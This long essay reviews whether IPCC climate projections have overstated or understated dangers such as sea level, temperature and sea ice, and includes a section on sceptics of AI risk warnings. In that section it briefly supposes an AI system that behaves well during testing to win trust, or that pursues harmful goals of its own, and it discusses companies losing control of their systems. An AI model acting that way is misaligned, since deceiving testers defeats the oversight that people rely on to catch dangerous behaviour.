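Eos' *Why the IPCC seems poised to eliminate its most extreme emissions scenario* reports that on 17 May 2026 President Trump posted "GOOD RIDDANCE" about the scenario and claimed that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, argued in *RCP8.5* that the scenario had misinformed many costly regulations. That is a fair complaint about rules that treated it as the default future. But the designers withdrew an assumption about emissions, which does not change the physics of how emissions cause warming. The World Climate Research Programme, which coordinates the modelling, notes in its *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 if the climate is sensitive enough. Hausfather gives the medium scenario a one-in-four chance of passing 4°C by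 2150.

The new high scenario falls between the positions of Kemp and Burgess. It emits more than SSP2-4.5, which Burgess's team thought a plausible high end, and about three-quarters as much as SSP3-7.0, which Kemp's team used. In *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, Pielke listed among the main claims of Kemp's side that the world was on track for as much as 3.9°C by 2100. Burgess and his colleagues were right that researchers relied on implausible emissions, but Hausfather's range for the medium scenario, 2.2 to 3.9°C, supports Kemp's upper figure.

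### Melting glaciers and failed apocalypses

The IPCC's best-known mistake also exaggerated the danger. In the Asia chapter of its 2007 volume on impacts, the IPCC put the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035 and perhaps sooner" at "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. Glaciers hundreds of metres thick can't melt that fast. The date came from a 2005 report by the conservation group WWF, which had taken it from a 1999 *New Scientist* article based on an interview with one glaciologist.

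Reviewers had questioned the passage in draft, but the writers kept it. In November 2009 India's environment ministry published a paper disputing that the glaciers were retreating so fast, and the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". Two months later the IPCC admitted that it had not properly applied its own standards of evidence.

The date never appeared in the Summary for Policymakers or the physical-science volume, and glaciologists did much to expose the error. One bad paragraph in thousands of pages doesn't show that the IPCC usually exaggerates. But this claim passed two rounds of review with almost no evidence, which counts against the idea that IPCC authors reliably demand extra proof of alarming claims.

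Exaggeration is easier to find outside the assessments. An essay in the magazine Asterisk cites a 2018 *Guardian* headline that said the UN had warned of 12 years left to limit "climate change catastrophe". The IPCC had actually estimated how soon emissions must fall to keep warming to 1.5°C, a target that diplomats had chosen. The essay also describes an Indian heatwave that researchers found climate change had made 30 times more likely, a figure that makes headlines, while their estimate that it was about one degree hotter as a result does not, though both can be correct.

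The essay contrasts such claims with the IPCC's caution and says the panel found no major global shifts in hurricanes, droughts, floods or wildfires. That is too sweeping, because in 2021 the IPCC judged it likely that the share of tropical cyclones reaching major strength had grown. Still, the essay treats the IPCC as a model of restraint, so it is hardly evidence that the IPCC exaggerates.

Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, collected 79 predictions of climate-related catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. They recorded the date each one gave for the catastrophe, whether the forecaster mentioned uncertainty and whether the forecaster was a scientist. They used the number of internet search results to measure each forecast's visibility. According to *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), a summary from their university, Carnegie Mellon,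 48 of the predicted dates had passed without an apocalypse by the end of 2020. On average, the 11 forecasts from before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years away, and the 68 later ones put it 21 years away.

About 43% of the forecasts mentioned no uncertainty about the date. Scientists mentioned this uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, and other people did so in less than half of theirs. The forecasts that left it out had more search results. People who think scientists keep predicting the end of the world may therefore mostly be remembering campaigners and celebrities. Some scientists are exceptions. The Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, for example, repeatedly predicted environmental collapse and described some of his predictions as near certain.

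We can't infer from the 48 failures how often climate scientists exaggerate. Rode and Fischbeck gathered only apocalyptic forecasts, which, as Rode says, can only be observed to fail. Some of the predictions were also deadlines for action. When Prince Charles warned of irretrievable collapse unless people acted by a certain date, the date could pass quietly even if he was right that the damage had become unavoidable. How badly a failure reflects on a forecaster also depends on how sure the forecaster was. A single failure refutes someone who was certain, but if 48 people each warn of an independent 5% risk, there is a 0.95⁴⁸, or roughly 9%, chance that none of the 48 events happens, which would be mildly surprising.

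### Those who call AI warnings speculative or self-serving

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks, but disagrees with both about how dangerous AI is. In October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that the idea of AI threatening humanity's existence was "complete B.S." LeCun argues that large language models lack lasting memory, a grasp of the physical world and the ability to plan, and that making them bigger won't fix this. In January 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that they were a dead end on the way to superintelligence.

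LeCun agrees that machines will one day be smarter than people. But he thinks the urge to dominate comes from human evolution and has nothing to do with intelligence. He also thinks engineers can build AI with goals and limits they set in advance, much as they learned to build safe jet engines. If he is right about language models, anyone who expects today's systems to lead soon to superintelligence is exaggerating. His argument does less to rebut warnings about catastrophic misuse, because a terrorist could do harm with an AI that has no urge to dominate.

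David Sacks, the investor Trump chose as his AI adviser, argued in August 2025 that events had proved the doomers wrong. He said they had predicted that the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he said, several companies' models had similar scores and kept overtaking one another. That October he accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulations that would suit it and hurt smaller companies. Sacks thinks AI could be dangerous, but he says he worries more about censorship and surveillance, as in Orwell's *1984*, than about a scenario like *The Terminator*.

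Sacks was right to hold forecasters to their predictions, but he did so too early, since many of them expected AI to speed up its own development later in the decade. Competition between companies also doesn't prove that AI is safe, because several companies could lose control of their systems.

The argument intensified again in September 2026. In *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, Sinha (2026) attributes this to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, who said AI might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. Sinha thinks that the panic about AI and the industry's utopian promises rest on the same misleading metaphors, which distract people from how computer systems work.

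Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, replied to Anthropic employees who had said that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. He argued that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine, or even whether it is possible. He thinks the companies avoid the technical questions by assuming that their models will work out the answers through recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly builds better AI. That idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. As the title suggests, Newport concedes that the attempt could do harm even if it fails.

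By November, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic's models improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and that AI help with the company's own research and coding accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. The estimate is evidence that AI is already speeding up AI development, though it doesn't prove that an intelligence explosion is coming. It also weakens Newport's objection, since the companies can now point to some of the work their models are doing.

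In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) remained unpersuaded. He noted that Anthropic had commissioned the report and had removed the evidence METR found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and an "intelligence explosion" is one of the promises behind the AI boom.

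Having an interest in exaggerating doesn't prove that someone has exaggerated. The sceptics have interests too. Sacks is a technology investor, and LeCun has founded a company to build a different kind of AI. Salvaggio's point about the missing evidence is stronger than his point about the share sale, because it gives outsiders a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on guessing at motives. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, think the heads of AI companies may be backing calls for a slowdown for selfish reasons, but that dismissing the danger on that account could be catastrophic. A company's warnings are also separate from an independent assessment, so if Coxon exaggerated, it doesn't follow that Bengio's team did.

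Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, gives sceptics a more careful way to disagree by separating claims about the direction of AI progress from claims about its speed and the size of its effects. A sceptic can accept that AI will do more and more AI research while doubting that this will transform the world within a few years. He thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the prediction of rapid transformation as the work of charlatans, since many well-informed people take it seriously.

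The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most developed case along these lines. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They argue that new abilities in the laboratory have little effect until organisations learn to use them, and that organisations move slowly in dangerous settings. They think this caution also protects against loss of control. A company would try out an AI system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so it should notice early if the system disastrously misreads its instructions.

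They called catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues harmful goals of its own, a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. The protection they describe depends on the system behaving the same way in important tasks as in minor ones. It could miss a system that behaved well during testing to win trust, or one that a company rushed to deploy without testing.

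Their view does not depend on AI staying weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that readers who had accepted the view because GPT-5 was disappointing might have misunderstood it. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was some break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement.

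By November 2026 they were setting up an organisation to look for that break, among other things. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and say they take recursive self-improvement seriously. But they see a growing gap between open-ended tasks and tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. They plan to repeat the test as models improve. They still expect slow-moving institutions to limit how fast AI changes society, and want governments to put more effort into making society resilient, with alignment as only one defence among many. Their main conclusion doesn't seem to have changed in 2026, but they have named a development that would change it and are testing for it.

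Narayanan and Kapoor also contributed to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, so its writers did not consult only people who think AI is extremely dangerous. If the report is milder than its most worried contributors would have liked, that may be because they had to agree on a text with colleagues who sincerely think the danger is smaller.

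## Were climate projections too low?

One can check whether climate scientists have understated the danger by comparing their projections with what happened. The result depends on the quantity compared, the IPCC report used and, more than one might expect, the year the comparison ends.

### Sea level

The best-known underestimate is of sea level rise. In its 2001 report, the IPCC gave a best estimate of less than 2 millimetres a year. *Recent Climate Observations Compared to Projections* (Rahmstorf, Cazenave and colleagues, 2007) found that satellites had measured a rise of 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006, which is 65% faster than even 2 millimetres a year. The observed rise stayed close to the very top of the IPCC's range.

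Rahmstorf and his colleagues warned that natural swings could explain much of the gap over so few years. But with five more years of data, Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave (2012), in *Comparing climate projections to observations up to 2011*, still found that sea level was rising 60% faster than projected, at 3.2 millimetres a year instead of 2.0. They also cited a comparison in the IPCC's 2007 report, in which models gave a rise of 1.2 millimetres a year for 1961 to 2003 and measurements gave 1.8. A temporary burst of melting can't explain a shortfall that lasted four decades. Badly modelled ice sheets can't explain it either, because the IPCC had used the measured loss from the ice sheets in its calculation.

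An earlier IPCC projection did much better. In 1996 the panel's most likely figure for sea-level rise over the next 30 years was almost 8 centimetres. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and their co-authors compared this in 2025 with the satellite record, which shows 9 centimetres. But the IPCC had underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres. Since the total was only a little over 1 centimetre too low, its estimates for the other contributions must together have been about 1 centimetre too high, partly offsetting the ice-sheet error.

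These errors may not continue to offset each other so closely. Suppose the underestimate for the ice sheets doubles to 4 centimetres over the next 30 years, while the opposite error stays at 1 centimetre. The projection would then be 3 centimetres too low. A projection that has been nearly right for decades can therefore still be a poor guide to future ice loss.

The 1996 figure works out at about 2.7 millimetres a year, so the IPCC moved further from the truth when it lowered its estimate in 2001. According to Brysse and colleagues, Roger Pielke found in a 2008 letter that the sea had risen more slowly than the median forecast in the IPCC's first report, in 1990, but faster than the forecasts in the next two reports. Garner, Weiss and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections*, attribute the drop between 1990 and 1996 mainly to lower temperature projections,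 though the IPCC may also have grown more timid in the 1990s.

In 2013 the IPCC raised its sea-level projections again, mostly because it now included faster changes in the ice sheets, which it had left out in 2007. These projections have done well so far. Camargo's *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* checked them against satellite measurements for 2007 to 2022. After natural variability was filtered out, the projections matched the measurements, within the projections' margins of error, over 96% of the ocean's area. They tended to be too high for the part of the rise that comes from water added to the sea, such as meltwater. Fifteen years is a short test, but the results don't suggest that the IPCC is still making the mistake of 2001.

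### Temperature

Projections of average temperature have no such record of being too low. Pielke (2013) compared the warming between 1990 and 2012 with the rate that each IPCC report had projected. The world had warmed at 47% of the rate projected in 1990, 91% of the rate projected in 1995, and 80% of the rates projected in 2001 and 2007. He used NASA's temperature record, the warmest of the four available. On these figures, the IPCC projected too much warming every time, and the gap for 1990 was much wider than Alexis Berg's comments on Linden's op-ed suggested. Pielke added that the mismatch hardly mattered for climate policy because it did not undermine the basic case for human influence.

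Six years earlier, Rahmstorf's team had found warming in the *upper* part of the range in the 2001 report. The findings differed mainly because the records ended in different years. The world warmed by 0.22°C per decade between 1990 and 2006, but by only 0.16°C per decade between 1990 and 2011, because the later years included low solar activity and several episodes of La Niña, a natural cooling of the tropical Pacific. When Rahmstorf, Foster and Cazenave removed such short-term influences, they got 0.20 and 0.18°C per decade, close to the IPCC's central projections in both cases. Choosing a different end year can therefore make it look as if scientists understated or overstated warming.

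In *Model-data-comparison, Lesson 2*, Stefan Rahmstorf (2008) raised two other objections to Pielke's method in the 2008 letter. Pielke had compared the observations with single lines and ignored the IPCC's ranges. Ranges matter because a measured gravitational acceleration of 9.81 metres per second squared supports a theory that predicts 9.84, give or take 0.05, but would refute it if the margin were only 0.01. Rahmstorf also pointed out that the 1990 scenario covered only greenhouse gases, while the real atmosphere also contained aerosols, fine particles that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

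In *Research pair finds global warming matched predictions from 1990*, Yirka (2012) reported that two other scientists, David Frame and Daithi Stone, had found the 1990 projection very close to what happened. People who found it twice too high were probably judging it by a different measure.

A temperature projection combines a forecast of emissions with a model of how the climate responds to them. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) assessed the two separately. It used forcing, the extra heating caused by human activity, measured in watts per square metre. Suppose a modeller assumes that forcing will grow by 1.5 watts over 30 years, and the model projects 0.9°C of warming, but forcing grows by only 1 watt and the world warms by 0.6°C. The projection is 50% too high. But each extra watt brings 0.6°C of warming both in the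 model and in reality, so the physics is right and the error comes from the assumed emissions.

Hausfather's team searched for papers published since 1970 that gave both future temperatures and future carbon dioxide levels, and added the projections from the first three IPCC reports, for a total of 17 projections. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. By that standard, 10 were consistent, 4 were too warm and 3 were too cool. When the team compared warming per unit of forcing instead, 14 were consistent.

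This explains most of the error in the 1990 report. The report projected that forcing would grow 55% faster than it did, so even if its physics had been perfect, the world should have warmed at only 1 ÷ 1.55, or about 65%, of the projected rate. Pielke's figure of 47% is lower still, but his comparison ended in 2012, after the run of cool years, while Hausfather's team continued to 2017.

Hansen, the best-known advocate of the view that scientists are reticent, also made one of the best-known overestimates of warming. In 1988 he published three scenarios and described the middle one as perhaps the most plausible. It overstated the warming that followed by about 54%. Much of the error came from forcing that grew 27% too fast, mainly because Hansen and his colleagues expected more methane and halocarbons, industrial gases that include the old refrigerants. Hausfather's team found that the model's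 response to forcing was consistent with observations.

The right comparison depends on the complaint. The corrected figures are the right test of whether climate scientists exaggerate the effect of greenhouse gases, and they show that the scientists do not. However, the 1990 projection was too high if read as a plain forecast.

Forecasters have also underestimated emissions. The blog post *Climate Scientists Erring on the Side of Least Drama* (dana1981, 2013) cites a US National Research Council report on China's emissions. The IPCC had relied on estimates of 3 to 4% annual growth, but a later province-by-province count put growth at 10 to 11%. Over a decade, 3.5% annual growth raises emissions by 41%, while 10.5% raises them by 171%. Yet atmospheric carbon dioxide followed the IPCC's 2001 projection almost exactly, partly because errors in estimating industrial emissions offset errors in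 estimating how much carbon the land and oceans absorb. Many researchers later leaned toward overestimating emissions, treating the high-emissions scenario RCP8.5 as the expected future.

More recently, some climate models have been too hot. Several of those prepared for the IPCC's 2021 report warm by more than 5°C when carbon dioxide doubles, against the panel's best estimate of 3°C. A simple average of all the models would have exaggerated future warming, so the IPCC adjusted the projections using observed temperatures and other evidence. If Hansen is right that the true figure is about 4.5°C, it adjusted them too far. But it had good reason to adjust them, because several of the hot models had also simulated more warming in recent decades than occurred.

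### Has warming sped up?

Since then, observations have moved closer to Hansen's view. Foster and Rahmstorf (2026), in *Global warming has accelerated significantly*, subtracted the estimated effects of El Niño (La Niña's warm counterpart), volcanic eruptions and changes in the sun from the temperature record. According to *Scientists Detect Sharp Acceleration in Global Warming* (2026), a news report on the study, the world warmed at about 0.35°C per decade over the last ten years, compared with an average of slightly below 0.2°C per decade between 1970 and 2015. The researchers were more than 98% certain of an acceleration in all five temperature records they used.

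Researchers tested for an acceleration in warming in two ways, by fitting a steadily bending curve and by fitting straight lines that meet at a corner. *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) reports that the corner fell around 2013 or 2014. That doesn't necessarily mean the pace changed suddenly then. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) explains that sudden and gradual changes of pace look almost the same in a short record. It also notes that an earlier study, using a different statistical approach, found no detectable surge.

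Other climate scientists are more guarded. RealClimate (2026), a blog by climate scientists, described the new study as "some evidence for acceleration" and its method of adjusting the temperatures as imperfect. Bugajski, Pedersen and Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming*, still call the question contested. They divided the world into a grid and looked for cells where they could be at least 90% sure that warming was speeding up. They found this in 13.6% of cells with data from 1970 to 1990, and in 39.7% with data up to 2026. A global average can hide an acceleration that is already clear in some places, particularly at high latitudes.

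Estimates of the current rate of warming also differ. *Scientists warn that global warming is accelerating* (ten Brinke, 2025) reports an annual review by dozens of climate scientists that put human-caused warming at 0.27°C per decade for 2015 to 2024, up from 0.19°C in the 1970s. *You Know That Terrifying Global Warning Threshold They've Been Worried About* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that two University of Kansas researchers found in October 2026 that the rate had doubled in 2011 to 2025, and projected that the world would pass 1.5°C of warming by 2028.

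Warming has probably accelerated, but by an uncertain amount. After ten years, a world warming at 0.35°C per decade is only 0.08°C hotter than one warming at 0.27°C, and a strong El Niño can add more than that for a year. An acceleration doesn't show that the projections were too low, since a model may include one. The Potsdam Institute's *Significant acceleration of global warming since 2015* notes that an increasing rate is within the scope of current models and that Foster and Rahmstorf did not study the causes. Cleaner air is one possible cause, because aerosols had been masking some of the warming. If the world keeps warming at 0.35°C per decade for another ten years, the IPCC's central estimates will be harder to defend.

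### Sea ice, permafrost and hurricanes

Brysse and her colleagues cited Arctic sea ice, as well as sea level and temperature, when they argued that scientists err on the side of least drama. They drew on a 2009 review of research published since the IPCC's 2007 report. The review, *The Copenhagen Diagnosis*, found that summer sea ice was melting much faster than in any of the models the IPCC had assessed, and that its extent had fallen well below the panel's worst case. The ice reached a record low in 2007 and another in 2012.

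That was a clear underestimate, but the two record years make it look larger than it was. The 2012 record still stood after the summer of 2025, and the summer minimum had shown little further decline. As with temperature, the size of the error depends on the year the comparison ends, and it looks largest when that year is a record low.

Permafrost, the frozen ground of the far north, holds about 1,672 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the atmosphere, and some of this escapes as greenhouse gas when the ground thaws. As of 2009, no IPCC projection had accounted for these emissions, so the risk was missing rather than forecast too low. Brysse and colleagues call this omission a potentially profound bias towards underestimating climate change. It could become one, but only some of the carbon will escape, and the older models that left it out still got the warming up to 2017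 about right.

Hurricanes don't fit the pattern. In 2007 the IPCC judged it "likely" that intense tropical cyclones had become more active in some regions since 1970, and "more likely than not" that people had contributed. Three years later, ten hurricane experts with a wide range of views were unsure whether the changes went beyond natural variation. They expected the strongest storms to become more frequent, but said so a little less firmly than the IPCC had. In 2012 the IPCC expressed only "low confidence" that people had influenced past hurricane activity. Brysse and colleagues accept that the IPCC had been somewhat more forceful than the ten experts, and conclude only that it hadn't exaggerated much. Their conclusion rests on comparing two sets of expert judgments, so it can't show whether either was right about the storms.

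### The top of the range

Garner and colleagues also traced how 74 studies of sea-level rise, published between 1983 and 2018, treated the tail risk. Where studies gave more than one estimate, the upper ones ranged from 1.3 to 1.8 metres in the 1980s, fell to between 0.6 and 0.9 metres by 2007, and have ranged from 0.5 to 2.5 metres since 2013. Scientists grew more confident that the worst cases could be ruled out, then changed their minds after observing faster changes in the ice sheets. Michael Oppenheimer (one of Brysse's co-authors) and others have called this "negative learning", in which new research temporarily moves scientists away from the right answer.

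For very high emissions, the IPCC's 2013 report gave a "likely" sea-level rise of 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100. Most of the upper estimates for high emissions from individual studies were above the IPCC's. Garner and colleagues conclude that the panel did err on the side of least drama.

Part of the gap arises because the sources report different percentiles. The IPCC's range runs roughly from the 17th to the 83rd percentile, while many studies report the 95th. If the IPCC's estimate followed a bell curve, its centre would be at 0.75 metres and its standard deviation would be about 0.24 metres, which would put the 95th percentile at 0.75 + 1.645 × 0.24, or about 1.15 metres. That is above the 0.98 metres at the top of the IPCC's range, but less than half of the 2.43 metres in the most alarming of the later studies for the same percentile. So differing percentiles can't explain the whole gap,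 though nobody will know until 2100 whether the alarming studies were right.

Garner and colleagues give other possible reasons, including the tendency of large groups to settle on moderate conclusions and the IPCC's preference for models that may underestimate the effect of warming ice. They also note that nobody published a new projection of global sea-level rise between the 2001 and 2007 reports, so the IPCC had little new high-end material to summarise in 2007.

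The 2013 range gave coastal planners no information about the worst sixth of the possible outcomes, which matter most when siting a nuclear power station. The IPCC did mention that part of the Antarctic ice sheet might become unstable and add several tenths of a metre, but headline figures tend to omit such caveats. According to an April 2026 paper summarised in the International Cryosphere Climate Initiative's *Cryosphere Capsules*, ice-sheet models still miss some processes, and governments may need to plan for at least a metre of rise this century.

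The same neglect may extend to temperature. Florian Jehn and colleagues, in work that Kemp's team cited, counted how often IPCC reports mention each level of warming. They found that warming of 3°C or more gets less attention than its likelihood warrants, and that the reports have increasingly focused on 2°C and below. Counting mentions is a crude method, because an author may write about 1.5°C only because governments asked for it, and a single chapter on 4°C could matter more than a hundred passing references. The likelihood of each level also depends on future emissions, which are now expected to be lower than they once were. But even in Hausfather's medium scenario, where current policies continue, the central estimate for 2100 is 2.9°C, so the chance of 3°C or more in that scenario is not far below one half.

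### Is there a pattern?

A sign test is the simplest way to check whether scientists lean towards low estimates. It counts the direction of each error and ignores the size. Brysse's paper and the reviews it draws on list eight things that turned out worse than projected or that the projections left out: sea level, melting ice sheets, ocean heat, Arctic sea ice, northern snow cover, rainfall in already wet places, carbon dioxide emissions and permafrost carbon. Average temperature and hurricanes were roughly as expected, so the test excludes them. If errors were equally likely in either direction, the chance that all eight would be underestimates would be 1 in 2⁸, or 1 in 256.

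The eight results are not independent. The sea rises because its water expands as it warms and because ice melts into it, so sea level, ocean heat and ice sheets largely share one error. Sea ice and snow cover both shrink when the north warms. Permafrost had no projection to test, and emissions depend more on economies than on the climate. That leaves about three independent results (sea level, northern ice and snow, and rainfall). If underestimates and overestimates were equally likely, the chance that all three would be underestimates is 1 in 8. Adding the 1990 overestimate of temperature makes it three underestimates out of four, and the chance of at least three is 5 in 16, or 31%.

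The reviews overlap as well. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that *The Copenhagen Diagnosis* used much of the same data as the 2007 comparison by Rahmstorf's team, but they present it as an independent analysis by a different group that agreed with the comparison. Rahmstorf co-wrote both, and Hansen also co-wrote the 2007 comparison. This overlap means that several reviews provide little more evidence than one, though it doesn't make the satellite measurements wrong.

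Another problem is how reviewers choose which projections to check. Suppose scientists make 20 projections, of which 10 prove too low and 10 too high. Reviewers who want to warn governments about unpleasant surprises will list the 10 that were too low, and a sign test on that list will put the probability of all 10 being too low by chance at 1 in 1,024. To avoid this, reviewers would have to choose the quantities before looking at the results, take them all from the same report and check them on the same date. Hausfather's team came closest, because it searched for temperature projections by a fixed rule. Of the seven projections that missed, four were too high and three too low.

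The record shows that IPCC reports from 1996 to 2007 repeatedly underestimated ice loss, and that the panel said too little about how high the sea might rise. It doesn't establish a general habit of underestimating climate change.

| Quantity | Projection | Outcome | Period | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level (1996 report) | Almost 8 cm | 9 cm | 30 years from the mid-1990s | Slightly low, with the ice-sheet part over 2 cm too low |
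| Sea level (2001 report) | Under 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year | 1993–2006 | Much too low |
| Regional sea level (2013 report) | Varies by region | Agreement over 96% of the ocean | 2007–2022 | About right |
| Temperature (1990 report) | About 0.3°C per decade | 47% of the projected rate | 1990–2012 | Too high, mainly because forcing grew more slowly |
| Temperature (17 projections) | Varies by model | 10 consistent, 4 too warm, 3 too cool | From publication to 2017 at the latest | No lean either way |
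| Summer Arctic sea ice (2007 report) | Gradual decline | Below the worst case | Up to 2012 | Too low, though the ice has since declined more slowly |
| Permafrost carbon | None | No comparison possible | As of 2009 | Left out |
| Hurricanes (2007 report) | Stronger storms likely | Experts slightly less sure | 2007–2012 | Not underestimated |
| Highest plausible sea level (2013 report) | No figure above the "likely" range | Unknown | To 2100 | Underreported |

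## Did accusations of alarmism cause the caution?

The IPCC understated some dangers, chiefly the loss of ice, and critics had been accusing climate scientists of alarmism for years, but these facts alone don't show that the accusations caused the understatement. *A simple climate change model for the concerned public* lists the search for consensus, worries about reputation, hostile commentators and government lobbying together as reasons why IPCC reports are too conservative. These possible causes, and gaps in the science itself, are worth examining separately because each should leave different evidence.

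| Explanation | What we should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Scientific norms | Scientists ask for extra evidence of dramatic claims even in fields nobody attacks, and give the same mild estimates in private |
| Fear of attack | Caution grows after attacks, mostly among the scientists under attack, who give higher estimates in private |
| Physics missing from the models | Estimates are too low only where the missing process matters, and rise when modellers add it |
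| Search for consensus | Group reports are milder than the members' own views, especially where members disagree about the worst case |
| Government approval | Summaries are milder than the chapters they summarise |

Several of these could be true at once, and a mild sentence on its own can't tell us which was at work.

### How the 2007 report lost a number

If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated, the sea would rise by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few millennia. In 2001 the IPCC judged that the ice sheet would be stable until 2100, and gave a very uncertain upper limit for how quickly it might lose ice after that. The 2007 report dropped both statements. *The rapid disintegration of projections* (O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, 2012) used interviews and IPCC documents to find out why.

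Between the two reports, researchers saw parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than the models simulated. Some experts thought this was a temporary fluctuation, but many others began to doubt the models. The scientists writing the physical-science volume had to decide what to publish.

Brysse and colleagues, including all three researchers from the 2012 study, describe four options. The IPCC authors could have used the existing models and explained what was wrong with them. They could have published rough estimates from simpler methods, but that research was only just appearing and had not passed peer review. They could have called their total a probable minimum. Instead they added up what they could calculate (the expansion of warming seawater, mountain glaciers and melting at the surface of the ice sheets), assumed that ice would keep flowing into the sea at about its recent rate,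 and left out any further acceleration.

The report did warn that "larger values cannot be excluded" and that its authors understood the effects too poorly to give an upper bound, according to slides by one of them, Jonathan Gregory of the University of Reading. But O'Reilly and colleagues think many readers remembered the table of numbers and forgot the caveat.

They agree with the IPCC authors that the old consensus collapsed mainly because of the new data, but add that new writing teams and a new chapter structure made the uncertainty harder to handle. Other teams on the same assessment, the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), handled uncertainty differently. The climate sensitivity team published a wide range of possible values with probabilities attached. The working group on impacts estimated that if nearly all the ice melted, the sea would eventually rise by about 7 metres from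 Greenland and 5 metres from West Antarctica.

This comparison counts against fear of attack as the main cause. All these teams faced the same critics at the same time, and a very high climate sensitivity is at least as alarming as a melting ice sheet. The team that assessed the ice sheet dropped an alarming statement, but it also dropped the reassuring 2001 judgment that the ice sheet was stable until 2100. Authors anxious to seem calm could have repeated that judgment.

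In *The Limits of Conventional Justification*, the philosopher Stephen John traces the missing prediction to the IPCC's choices about which peer-reviewed papers to include. A deadline that excludes the latest research isn't biased in itself, since it delays good news as well as bad, but in this case the latest research was more alarming. Soon after the report came out, several scientists published estimates of sea-level rise as high as 2 metres.

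Some of the IPCC authors told the interviewers that they had judged as best they could with the information available. Oppenheimer had publicly criticised the decision in 2007, so the study is not neutral work. But the climate scientist Judith Curry, who usually accuses the IPCC of overconfidence, read it and found no "shenanigans" by the scientists. In *On the rapid disintegration of projections* (2012), she blamed the IPCC for being too confident in 2001 and for not explaining in 2007 what had changed.

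### A false alarm over the Arctic

Research on the ozone layer provides better evidence that accusations can make scientists cautious. In February 1992, NASA scientists announced that an ozone hole like Antarctica's could open over the Arctic that spring. They had found very high levels of chlorine monoxide there, a sign that chemicals would destroy a lot of ozone once sunlight returned. But no hole appeared, because the late winter was warmer than expected and the icy clouds on which the key reactions take place did not form.

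The politics differed from those of climate change because governments had already agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut ozone-depleting chemicals. Conservative newspapers still attacked the scientists. The *Washington Times* said NASA had cried wolf to serve an environmental ideology. Melvyn Shapiro, a scientist at another government agency, implied that the affair was "Chicken Little research". An unnamed NASA spokesman then said the agency would issue no more press releases "until we have a complete story to tell".

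Brysse and colleagues conclude that political pressure from the right changed scientists' views about how they ought to behave. The order of events is consistent with this, and the spokesman came close to admitting it. But the forecast had also failed, and a false alarm gives an agency reason to be more careful regardless of who complains. A better test would be a case where critics attacked a warning that came true. The spokesman was also talking about press releases, so we can't infer from his remark that ozone scientists lowered the estimates in their assessments.

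The *Washington Times* complained that the warning lacked the "disinterested, objective" tone people expect of scientists and that it was not peer-reviewed. Scientists hold themselves to these same standards, so one who took the criticism to heart might have been afraid of the newspaper or simply agreed with it. The danger was real. In early 2011, after an unusually long cold spell, the Arctic developed an ozone hole comparable to those seen in some years over Antarctica.

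### Seepage and the warming "pause"

Critics may also influence scientists who are not afraid of them. In *Seepage*, Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues (2015) proposed that opponents' arguments can shape scientists' language and questions even when the scientists reject those arguments. They called this seepage. In a summary of the paper, Lewandowsky, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, describes three mechanisms that could produce it.

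Stereotype threat is people's reaction to being reminded of an unflattering stereotype of their group. Scientists who keep hearing that they are alarmists may play down a danger to avoid fitting the stereotype. Pluralistic ignorance arises when a minority opinion gets so much attention that people in the majority think they are outnumbered. If commentators keep repeating that the IPCC exaggerates, scientists who disagree may wrongly feel alone and keep quiet. The third-person effect is people's tendency to think persuasion works better on others than on themselves. A scientist who feels immune to the critics' arguments may not notice when the critics' vocabulary comes into common use.

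Psychologists established these effects outside climate science, and Lewandowsky acknowledges that showing they changed how climate scientists work is "a different matter". He and his colleagues look for two signs of seepage: scientists have adopted language or assumptions from outside their community or from a few dissenters, and this departed from their earlier practice without a good reason.

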